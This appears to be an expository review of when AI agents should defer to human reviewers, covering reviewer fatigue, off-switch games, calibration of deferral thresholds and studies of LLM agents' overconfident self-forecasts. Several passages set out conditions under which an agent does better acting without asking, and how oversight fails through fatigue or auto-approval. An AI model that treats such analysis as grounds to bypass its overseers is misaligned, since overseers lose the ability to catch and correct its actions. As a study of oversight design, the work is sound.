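If reviewers become less careful with each request, deferring more can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take. A program gives each action a risk score and defers those above a cutoff. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of requests reaches a set capacity. After that, reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer reaches this minimum by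 the 65th request.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to defer | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the program defers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed this fatigue and did not measure it in people. As Turan says, safety peaks below full deferral as a direct result of that assumption. The exact shares also depend on the test set. Turan chose hard cases and labeled two-thirds of the actions as dangerous, so the share of 64% to 72% should not be applied to ordinary work, where most actions are harmless.

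*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) includes fatigue in the deferral policy, which considers both the present case and the number of cases the human has already handled. In one of the paper's fatigue curves, the human's accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% as they warm up, and then declines toward 70%. Zhang and colleagues took the general shape from psychological research, but their humans are also simulated.

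In the multiple stopping model, fatigue breaks the premise that the reward for a review depends only on the hidden state. Take the original two-date example, and suppose a tired engineer's second review catches only half of the errors. It is then worth 3 if the agent is off track, instead of 8. An agent with two reviews can ask now and have a tired reviewer at the second date, which adds 2.016b − 0.096, or wait and have a fresh one, which is worth 0.224 + 4.896b. It should ask now if

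10b − 2 + 2.016b − 0.096 ≥ 0.224 + 4.896b,

so the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.326. Even though the agent has a review for each date, it should wait for a better reason to ask while the engineer is still fresh.

The most direct evidence about people comes from Anthropic, which sells a coding agent. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent and approved or rejected its commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

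This decline is consistent with fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. They also worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not harm their own projects. Anthropic presented the results as a reason to replace the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

If these figures are even roughly right, Turan's assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything is a bigger problem than the assumed rate of fatigue. The testers missed most dangerous commands from the start. To see what this does to the one-shot rule, suppose a reviewer catches a share s of the agent's errors and never rejects a right action. Deferring is then worthwhile when

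p < 1 − c_l/(s × c_w).

For the script that rewrites customer records, where an error costs a hundred times as much as a review, the threshold was 99%. It falls to 94% if s is 17% and to 80% if s is 5%. For an ordinary change to the billing code, where an error costs four times as much as a review, deferring would never be worthwhile at either value of s.

An engineer who spends $50 worth of time on a review should catch far more than someone who glances at a prompt. The form of the request seems to matter too. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits. The difference suggests that people examine plans more closely, although a rejected plan was not necessarily a bad one.

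Too many prompts can also lead people to stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent acted under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge how the command would affect the files.

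Reviewers may also change over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of code written by humans fell over the same period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habit explains the pattern better than justified trust does, but they did not directly measure the code's quality and cannot rule out that it improved. If habit is the cause, a review budget that resets with every task will not prevent the rise in approvals.

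Professional reviewers' accuracy also varies within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy patients in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Their own system tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and adjusts how often it defers, so it can respond to both fatigue and recovery after a break without assuming that accuracy follows a particular curve. It learns about the expert only from deferred cases that someone later checks, so the problem of censored outcomes also applies to its estimates of the expert's accuracy.

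### When each side knows something different

An agent may need a person's judgment because only that person knows what they want. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) uses this idea to argue that a robot should let a person switch it off. The robot is trying to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is. It can take an action, switch itself off, or wait and let the person choose whether it acts or is switched off.

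Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Acting is worth 7 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows the true value and chooses rationally, waiting is worth 9 on average, because the person will block the action when it is harmful. Such a person overrules the robot only when that improves the outcome, so waiting is never worse than acting, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either helpful or harmful.

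This argument assumes that reviews don't reduce the payoff and that the person is competent. In the example, the robot should act if a review reduces the payoff by more than 2. If reviews don't reduce the payoff but the person chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 9 − 11e, and the robot should act when e is above 18%. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of an autonomous car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off.

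People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derive a simple rule for one model of such a person. If the robot's belief about the action's value has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it should wait when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β),

where β measures how erratic the person's choices are. With β at 5, the person would allow an action worth −10 about 12% of the time. If σ is 10, the robot should then wait when μ is between −10 and 10, act when it is higher, and switch off when it is lower. With β at 10, the range shrinks to between −5 and 5.

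Agrawal and colleagues also show that agents that would each wait if alone may not wait as a group. This does not happen when the combined value of two agents' actions is the sum of their separate values. But suppose each agent expects its action to be worth 8 alone and to add 15 if the other agent also acts. With σ at 10 and β at 5, each would wait if alone but would act without asking if it expected the other to act.

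The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and find that always deferring can be a mistake even when the person is perfectly rational and reviews are free. In their example, an agent has code for deleting some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows whether the code is of a legacy or modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

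| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user's best response is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. This gives an overall average of 1. The best policy is for the agent to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code, while the user answers as before. The average rises to 1.75 because the user no longer blocks legacy code on version 1.0, and this gain outweighs the loss from sometimes running it on version 2.0.

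The agent could do better still by telling the user which type of code it has. The user would then make the right choice in every case, for an average of 2, and always asking would be optimal again. Garber and colleagues prove in general that the agent can always defer if it can pass on everything it has observed. But when communication is more limited, giving the user more information or letting the agent send a short message sometimes makes it optimal for the agent to defer less often.

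An agent that simply hands a decision to a human can waste its own evidence. In an example from *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025), a model's evidence narrows four possible answers to two, so it is right half the time. A human expert has a different piece of evidence. Choosing between the model's answer and the expert's can leave errors that neither could avoid alone, but a model with both pieces of evidence is always right.

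*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) turns the off-switch game into a model of routine oversight. An agent repeatedly chooses whether to act or ask, while a human chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. The human can intervene only if the agent asks. Overman and Bayati prove that if the agent gains by acting more independently, the human is no worse off, provided that the two sides' incentives fit together in a particular way and asking carries a penalty of a kind the proof specifies. They treat these conditions as requirements for the system's designer. In a test with simulated tools, they trained two language models to play the two roles, and safety violations fell. Since a model played the human, the test does not show how people would respond.

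Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a case where the human does not take a request as a warning. A warehouse robot is about to lift an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way, but the operator cannot see this and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. The lift is worth 430 if it is safe and −840 if it is not, so the operator's expected value for it is +49. An operator who does not treat the robot's request as evidence of danger will therefore approve the lift. Asking reduces the payoff by 100 and would change nothing, so the robot goes ahead and the shelf collapses. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the robot asks and the operator stops the lift. Tong's robot can only go ahead or ask, and one that could also decline might avoid the accident by itself.

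The operator should stop the lift when the probability of a hazard is above 34%. Suppose the robot asks about every hazardous lift and also about some safe ones. If 30% of lifts are hazardous, a request raises the probability above 34% as long as the robot asks about fewer than 84% of the safe lifts. If only 3% are hazardous, it must ask about no more than 6% of the safe ones. Limiting the number of requests can therefore save the operator's time and also make each request stronger evidence of a hazard.

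## What poor calibration does to a threshold rule

The thresholds so far apply to correct probabilities. In practice an agent has only a score, which it uses in place of the true probability, and the loss from a wrong score depends on how it is wrong. If the scores are too high or too low but still rank decisions correctly, moving the threshold can eliminate the loss. If decisions that need different treatment get the same score, no threshold can separate them.

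### Errors that a new threshold can absorb

Let p be the probability that the agent's intended action is right, and suppose the best rule is to defer when p < t. If the agent's score is g(p), where g is strictly increasing, then p < t exactly when g(p) < g(t). Deferring when the score is below g(t) therefore gives the same decisions, however badly calibrated the score is.

For example, an agent that overstates its odds of being right by a factor of three gives a score of 90% when its true chance of being right is 75%, because odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1. If an error costs $200 and a review costs $50, its threshold should be 90% instead of 75%. Its deployers can find this threshold without knowing about the overstatement if they test many thresholds on enough real outcomes and choose the one with the lowest cost.

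The same argument applies to the multiple stopping problem with two hidden states, as long as the agent updates its belief correctly and distorts only the final number. Each of the L thresholds then moves to a new value, but their order stays the same.

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, prove a more general version using the calibration curve, which gives the share of right answers among cases with each score. If this curve never falls as the score rises, some threshold on the score does as well as any rule that uses only the score. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly shows that a single threshold is best for model cascades if the small model's error rate never rises with its confidence. When the reviewer also makes mistakes, a single threshold is best only if the average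 saving from a review changes sign just once as the score rises. This condition can fail even when the score is perfectly calibrated, as it did for the hopeless decisions in the previous section.

How much a calibration error harms a threshold rule depends little on the size of the error. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that is easy to adapt to deferral. Suppose an agent is right on 75% of its decisions, and its score is 74.9% for every right decision and 75.1% for every wrong one. A constant score of 75% would be perfectly calibrated, so each score is only 0.1 percentage points away from a calibrated one. But with the threshold at 75%, the agent defers all its right decisions and acts on all its wrong ones, at an average cost of $87.50. The best threshold would make it defer everything or nothing, at an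 average cost of $50. Deferring the high scores instead of the low ones would cost only $12.50.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested their theory on six language classifiers and 14 hate-speech datasets, at thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. Their estimate of the loss from miscalibration at the chosen threshold predicted the benefit of recalibration well, with a squared correlation of 0.88. Standard measures of calibration error predicted that benefit very poorly, because a badly calibrated classifier can still put every case on the right side of the threshold.

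### The cost of leaving the threshold alone

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that adding a constant bias μ to every probability has the same effect as lowering the threshold by μ. They also prove that, if nobody adjusts the threshold to compensate, the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. An agent that overstates its chance of being right by 10 points, with its threshold at 75%, acts whenever the true probability is at least 65%. Between 65% and 75% it should defer, and acting costs up to $20 more than a review. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average loss is $1 per decision. A bias of 20 points raises that loss to $4, because the agent makes twice as many wrong choices and each costs twice as much on average.

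Raising the threshold to 85% corrects the 10-point bias completely. The same bias is harder to correct when errors are more serious, because the threshold is already higher. For the script that rewrites customer records, the threshold is 99%, so the corrected threshold would be 109%. Since a probability cannot exceed 100%, the agent's score is 100% whenever the true probability is 90% or higher, and its deployers cannot distinguish decisions that are 99% safe from those that are 90% safe.

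Errors usually vary from case to case. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, bounds their cost for an agent that can hand its whole task to a stronger model. Let b be the true probability that the agent will succeed and b̂ its estimate, and suppose a wrong answer costs c_w. If the threshold is the point where finishing alone and handing over cost the same, the average excess cost of using b̂ is at most

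c_w × E|b − b̂|.

Using the estimate b̂ instead of b changes the decision only if the threshold lies between them. The extra cost is then c_w times the distance from b to the threshold, so it is at most c_w times the distance from b to b̂. If errors cost $200 and the estimate is off by 5 percentage points on average, the extra cost averages at most $10 per decision.

The bound fails at other thresholds. In Shaikh's counterexample, an error has a loss of 1 and the two choices have equal expected loss at 0.75, but the agent uses a threshold of 0.5. If b is 0.49 and b̂ is 0.51, the agent finishes alone when it should hand over. The estimate is off by only 0.02, but the mistake adds 0.26 to the expected loss. A bound for this case needs a second term, equal to the difference in expected loss between the two choices at the threshold, multiplied by the probability that b and b̂ fall on opposite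 sides of it.

This restriction matters in long tasks, where the agent can continue now and still hand over later. In Shaikh's 40-step simulation, the point where finishing alone and handing over are equally good falls from 0.83 at the first step to 0.75 at the last. The best thresholds before the last step are only 0.02 to 0.08, so the simpler bound does not apply to them.

Shaikh advises designers to improve calibration before tuning thresholds, because "thresholds cannot compensate for a miscalibrated posterior". That claim is too strong. The agent that triples its odds has a large average error, but a threshold of 90% removes the loss completely. Shaikh's bound does not cover this case because it applies the same threshold to b and b̂.

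### Confidently wrong cases

Another of Shaikh's simulations shows an error that moving the threshold would not fix. The agent would succeed at 60% of its tasks on its own, and each step produced a signal that tended to differ between successes and failures. Shaikh then gave some of the failing tasks the same signals as successful ones. As the share of failing tasks with these signals rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The agent also went from handing over 47% of tasks to handing over 37%, even though it needed more help.

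Better calibration would have changed little here, although Shaikh presents this as the effect of miscalibration. When 30% of failures look like successes, these disguised failures make up 12% of all tasks, and actual successes make up 60%. After a run of convincing signals, a calibrated agent would put its chance of success at 60/72, or 83%. This is above the final threshold of 75%, so the agent would still finish those tasks alone. Calibration would change that decision only if more than half of the failures were disguised. The agent's main problem is poor discrimination, because nothing it observes distinguishes the disguised failures from the successes.

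Shaikh warns that a low calibration error does not guarantee good decisions, and recommends the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). The Brier score penalizes poor discrimination as well as poor calibration, but the signals an agent receives limit how low its score can go.

### One score for two kinds of task

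Discrimination can also fail when biases cancel out. Suppose an agent works on two equally common kinds of task and has a score of 0.7 on both. It is right 90% of the time on the first kind and 50% on the second. If a review costs 1 and an error costs 4, the average costs are:

| Rule | First kind | Second kind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on both | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Defer both | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
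| Act on the first, defer the second | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Any threshold on the score treats both kinds the same, so the lowest cost it can reach is 1.0. Recalibration cannot help because the score is already calibrated. Among all decisions with a score of 0.7, the agent is right 70% of the time. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found offsetting errors in GPT-5-mini, which underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points in loan decisions and overestimated it by as much as 27 points in decisions about toxic comments.

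Statisticians call this problem grouping loss. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) splits the expected loss of a score into three parts: one from miscalibration, one from grouping different cases under the same score, and one that would remain even with the best use of all the available information. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) looks for grouping loss in language models by comparing error rates between subgroups of answers with equal confidence.

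Perez-Lebel and colleagues derive limits on the loss from grouping, using only the average and variance of the true probabilities behind a score. In the example, the average is 0.7 and the variance is 0.04. With a penalty of 4 for each error and a threshold of 0.75, their formulas give a loss between 0.02 and 0.31 per decision. The actual loss is 0.3, close to the maximum, because the two kinds of task lie on opposite sides of the threshold. If almost all the true probabilities were on the same side, the same variance would cause little loss.

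Deployers can correct this by using more information than the score. If they know which kind of task the agent is doing, they can set a threshold for each kind or recalibrate the score separately within each kind. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested a version of this recalibration that groups cases automatically. It improved decisions and took little computation, but retraining part of the model improved them more. More elaborate ways of recalibrating the single score did no better than a simple one.

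A deployer cannot rely on the usual calibration measures to find this problem. Rossellini and colleagues show that expected calibration error, the average gap between scores and observed frequencies, limits how much any re-mapping of the scores can save. Because this error is hard to estimate reliably, they propose Cutoff Calibration Error, which compares outcomes with scores over whole intervals. If Cutoff Calibration Error is 0.01 and a wrong action costs $200, an increasing re-mapping can save at most $4 per decision. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) notes that the guarantee for arbitrary re-mappings weakens as the number of possible actions grows. In the two-task example, both measures are zero, even though telling the tasks apart would save 30%.

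### More than two states, and more than one update

The invariance argument relies on beliefs having a single order, which an increasing function preserves. Beliefs about three or more states have no such order.

Suppose a review is worth 8 if the agent has made a serious error, 1 if it has made a minor one, and −2 if the agent is on track. If the agent gives these states probabilities of (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), a review is worth 1.3 on average. At (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), it is worth 1.2. Now suppose the agent exaggerates its confidence by squaring each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If there were only two states, this would preserve the order of the beliefs, and changing the threshold would correct for it. With three states, the beliefs become about (0.20, 0.02, 0.78) and (0.11, 0.44, 0.44), and a review seems to be worth 0.02 at the first and 0.44 at the second, which reverses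 their ranking.

The distorted beliefs still contain all the original information, so some boundary would give the right decisions. But squaring generally turns a straight boundary into a curved one, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues' algorithm searches only straight boundaries.

Repeated updating causes problems even with two states, because an error in one update carries over into the next. Suppose the billing agent takes test results too seriously and squares their likelihood ratios, so that a failed test multiplies the odds of being off track by 9 instead of 3. Suppose also, for simplicity, that no new mistakes appear between tests. One piece of work starts with a 10% chance of being off track and then fails two tests. The odds should go from 1 to 9 to even, for a belief of 50%, but the agent arrives at 90%. Another piece has no tests and a 60% chance of being off track because the instructions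 were unclear. The second piece is riskier, but the agent ranks the first higher, so no threshold on its belief would make it defer on the second and not the first.

In Shaikh's worst-case analysis, small errors in the estimated likelihood ratios add up, so the belief's error grows in proportion to the number of updates. Shaikh therefore recommends fitting the belief at each step directly to outcomes, for example with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting non-decreasing curve. This works well if the error depends mainly on how many steps the agent has taken. For example, *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) finds that agents' confidence falls during a task by similar amounts whether they succeed or fail. A threshold that changes with each step could adjust for that fall, but it would not help distinguish successes from failures.

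### Counting the same evidence twice

An agent can misjudge how much evidence it has as well as what the evidence means. Suppose the billing agent believes it is 60% likely to be off track. It compares a sample of old and new invoices, and they match. A match is a quarter as likely when the agent is off track as when it is on track, so the odds that it is off track fall from 60:40 to 15:40, or 27%. With plenty of reviews left, the threshold is 20%, as in the two-date example, so the agent should still ask for a review.

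But suppose the agent then reads the log of the comparison, and later finds its own note that the invoices matched. If it treats the log and the note as new evidence, it divides the odds by 4 three times instead of once. Its belief falls to 2%, and it carries on without asking. In the units of that example, a review is worth 0.73 on average, but the agent calculates −1.77.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that the content of reports is not enough to prevent this mistake. Suppose two reports agree, each is right 70% of the time, and the two possible answers were equally likely beforehand. The probability that the reports are right is 70% if the second is a copy of the first, and 84.5% if they are independent. The words may be identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only the reports must be off by at least 7 percentage points in one of them. To do better, the agent needs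 a record of where each piece of evidence came from.

Counting each source once is not always right, because a second look at the same source can reveal something new. In Bara's model, where errors follow a normal distribution, m reports with correlation ρ are worth

m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent reports. If the correlation is 0.5, three reports are worth 1.5. Applied to the billing agent as a rough guide, this would reduce the odds by a factor of 8 and the belief to 16%, so the agent would be right not to ask.

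Bara also tested the effect of ignoring these correlations. A small language model read memos about fictional companies and estimated their revenue, and a formula combined its estimates into a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. With one estimate, the range contained it 94% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, treated as independent, the range contained it only 26% of the time. With 16 estimates from 16 different memos, the range contained it 93% of the time.

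Some models can weigh dependent evidence correctly when told how it is related. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports from two sources and stated exactly how the reports from each source were related. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost perfectly, while Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three copies as about 2.9 independent reports. Telling the models to count each source once improved Haiku's answers when the reports were copies, but it made all three models' answers worse when the reports were independent. An agent in the middle of a task usually has no description of how its checks are related.

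Changing the threshold can compensate for double counting if the agent double-counts in the same way on every task. Shaikh simulated an agent that treated its signals as independent when they had a correlation of 0.6 from one step to the next. After the threshold was retuned, the total cost was 0.158, compared with 0.153 in a similar simulation with independent signals. Every task started from the same belief and the agent overcounted the signals in the same way each time, so its exaggerated belief rose and fell with the correct one. This is probably why the difference in cost was small.

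The billing agent may double count only some of the time. It might reach a belief of 2% by counting one check three times, when the right belief is 27%, or by running three independent checks, when 2% is correct. A review is worthwhile only in the first case, but a threshold has to treat both cases the same way, as it does with the two kinds of task.

Deployers can look for this error without knowing any outcomes. If an agent updates correctly and the hidden state is fixed, its present belief doesn't predict whether its next belief will be higher or lower. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests this by measuring how well a language model's present belief predicts the next change. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) interprets the slope of that relationship as zero for correct updating, positive for entrenchment and negative for overreaction. An agent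 that counts old evidence again moves further in the direction it already favors, which tends to produce a positive slope.

The test needs adjusting when the hidden state can change. The billing agent has a 4% chance of going off track at each step, so even with perfect updating, its belief should rise on average by 4% of its distance from 1. The slope would be −0.04, which looks like slight overreaction. The test also cannot detect poor discrimination, because an agent that always says 70% passes by never changing its belief.

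### Scoring a review by the agent's own belief

Tuning the thresholds in simulation may not reveal any of these errors, because of how the simulation calculates the reward for a stop. The algorithm published by Krishnamurthy and colleagues adds r·π, the average reward under the current belief, instead of r(i), the reward in the simulated state.

If the model is correct, both methods give the same result on average, and using the belief reduces noise. For example, when the billing agent's belief is 27%, the reward in the simulated state is either 8 or −2, but the belief-weighted reward is 0.73.

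But if the agent's belief is wrong, the reward is wrong too. In the double-counting example, the belief is 2%, so the algorithm would score a review at −1.77 and count the agent's decision not to ask as correct. Running the algorithm on real test results would not fix this, because the rewards would still come from the agent's belief. Using r(i) would not fix it either if the simulation drew its states and signals from the same wrong model. The error would show up only if the states or outcomes came from outside that model, such as from the recorded attacks that Hammar and Stadler used.

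Scoring by belief can even favor worse beliefs. Suppose the true probability of being off track is always 30%, so every review is worth 1. An agent that knows this asks for a review every time and earns 1 on average. Another agent's belief is 2% half the time and 58% the other half, at random. It asks for a review only at 58%, where the belief-weighted reward is 3.8, so its average score is 1.9. Its real average reward is 0.5, because it skips half of the useful reviews. A designer who used this score to compare two ways of updating beliefs would choose the second agent's.

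### What real outcomes repair, and what drift undoes

Tuning the threshold on real outcomes avoids this problem because the harm a mistake does is independent of what the agent believed. Tuning can correct a constant bias, any other distortion that keeps scores in the same order, and double counting that is the same in every task. It cannot separate cases with the same score, but deployers can find out whether those cases need separating by recording the kind of task with each outcome.

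For a single decision, deployers need outcomes mainly for scores near the right threshold. About 75 outcomes at similar scores are enough to estimate an accuracy near 75% to within 10 points. A threshold of 99% requires a much finer estimate, and measuring an accuracy of 97% to within 2 points takes about 300 outcomes. Deployers need separate outcomes for each kind of task, and the agent's ordinary records will be missing many of them because of censoring.

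A tuned threshold also stops being correct if the relationship between scores and outcomes changes. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju find that two models from the same family can be miscalibrated in opposite directions. Suppose deployers raise the threshold from 75% to 85% because their agent overstates its accuracy by 10 points, and then switch to a model that understates its accuracy by 10 points. The new model defers whenever the true probability is below 95%. If probabilities are spread evenly, this costs $4 per decision, whereas leaving the threshold at 75% would have cost $1.

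The mix of tasks can also change. In the example with two kinds of task, the best rule based on the score is to defer everything when both kinds are equally common, and to act on everything once the first kind makes up more than 62.5% of the work. At 90%, acting on everything gives an average loss of 0.56, while the old threshold still gives 1.0. A separate rule for each kind of task would give 0.46 and would not need retuning, because the accuracy within each kind has not changed.

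Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, argue that some miscalibration is unavoidable when conditions change, and ask which threshold to use when only an upper limit on the error is known. Their approach belongs with the robust rules discussed later. Retuning requires someone to notice that conditions have changed, and the number of requests can mislead them. In Shaikh's simulation of confidently wrong cases, requests fell as accuracy got worse, so a team that tracked only requests could easily mistake the drop for progress.

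## How well language-model agents judge their own chance of failure

To use a threshold rule, an agent must estimate probabilities that help predict which of its decisions will fail, and it must base its decisions on those estimates. Researchers tested both requirements in 2026, mostly on models that newer ones have since replaced.

### Forecasts before, during and after the work

In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues published *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, a study of 100 programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and separate agents built on the same models forecast whether each attempt would succeed. The first forecast came before the work began, from an agent that could read the code but not run it. Further forecasts came a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and the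 last came from an agent that saw the finished patch.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

AUROC is a standard measure of how well forecasts separate successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

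All three models' forecasts were far too high and separated successes from failures poorly. For every model, the forecast made before the work had a higher AUROC than the one made after it, even though the later forecaster had more information. With only 100 tasks, each of these differences could be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws the forecaster's attention away from the task's difficulty. For a task that required a new dark-mode setting in a web browser, the early forecast was 45%, because the agent judged that it might not find the setting's exact name without outside documentation. The forecast after the work was 82%, but the patch failed.

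For GPT-5.2-Codex, the researchers also tried Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from the original forecasts to the observed outcomes. The expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. With 100 tasks, the success rate alone has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points, so they probably fitted and tested the curve on the same tasks. The AUROC stayed at 0.58 because a rising curve doesn't change the ranking of the tasks.

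If an error costs $200 and a review costs $50, letting this agent act on every task costs an average of $130 per task, because 65% of its patches fail. After rescaling, most forecasts would be close to 35%, well below the 75% threshold, so the agent would defer nearly every task, at about $50 each. This is much cheaper, but anyone who knew the 35% success rate could do the same without forecasts. If the forecasts perfectly separated successes from failures, the engineer would review only the failures, and the average cost would fall to $32.50 per task.

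Asking the forecaster to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the patch was correct, also lowered the forecasts. GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts fell by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, an effect that rescaling could achieve better. The other two models' forecasts fell more on failures than on successes, by 18 points against 5 for Gemini and 16 against 8 for Claude. Their AUROCs rose to 0.57 and 0.64, though neither gain was statistically significant by itself. Forecasts with the bug-finding prompt cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

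Claude's confidence fell most steeply during the work, from an average forecast of 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. For all three models, the average forecasts for tasks they solved and tasks they failed stayed within 5 points of each other. Claude lost slightly more confidence on tasks it went on to solve (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points). With a fixed threshold, such an agent would tend to act early in a task and defer late, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

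A second opinion from another model would not have helped much either. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

Discrimination is stronger on some other tasks. GPT-5.2, released in late 2025, had an AUROC of 0.747 on simulated airline customer-service requests, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that accuracy scores do not show whether agents fail predictably. Its accompanying public dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, reports that agents' calibration is improving while their discrimination stagnates.

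*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, November 2026) reports the same combination of bad probabilities and some useful ranking in a newer model. On August 12, 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and gave a probability for each. It then worked on them until September 1. The researchers excluded 13 entries that were already solved or poorly stated. On the other 87, the average forecast was 62%, and the model settled nine, or 10%.

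The model settled 6 of the 26 problems to which it had assigned at least a 70% chance of success, and 3 of the other 61. The AUROC was 0.714, with a standard error of about 0.10 because there were only nine successes. The model had also chosen the problems itself, so the test does not show how it rates problems that look hard to it. Khaitan and colleagues conclude that such forecasts can help people choose which problems to work on, but not estimate how likely a solution is. An agent with a small review budget similarly needs to pick out its riskiest decisions, and deployers can correct for forecasts that are too high or too low by tuning the threshold.

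### The thresholds models already use

An agent that decides for itself when to defer also applies some threshold, even if nobody chose it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate the models' own predictions tended to be. They define a model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
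| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were always right. The prompts did not mention costs, but under the one-shot rule each threshold corresponds to a cost ratio. GPT-5-mini behaved as if an error cost about twice as much as a review, and Llama 4 Maverick as if it cost more than 12 times as much. A model's size did not predict its threshold.

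The researchers then left out the accuracy information and used how often each model escalated to infer the accuracy it seemed to assume. The inference is rough, because several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as the stated accuracy rose. The assumed accuracy was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. For Qwen3.5-9B it was too high almost everywhere, by up to 41 points. Raising the threshold would therefore help Qwen much more than GPT-5-mini, whose large errors in opposite directions cancel out.

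Better prompts brought the models closer to the right threshold. With an error costing four times as much as a review, the threshold should be 75%, and the share of decisions that matched this rule was:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy information only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost of an error | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

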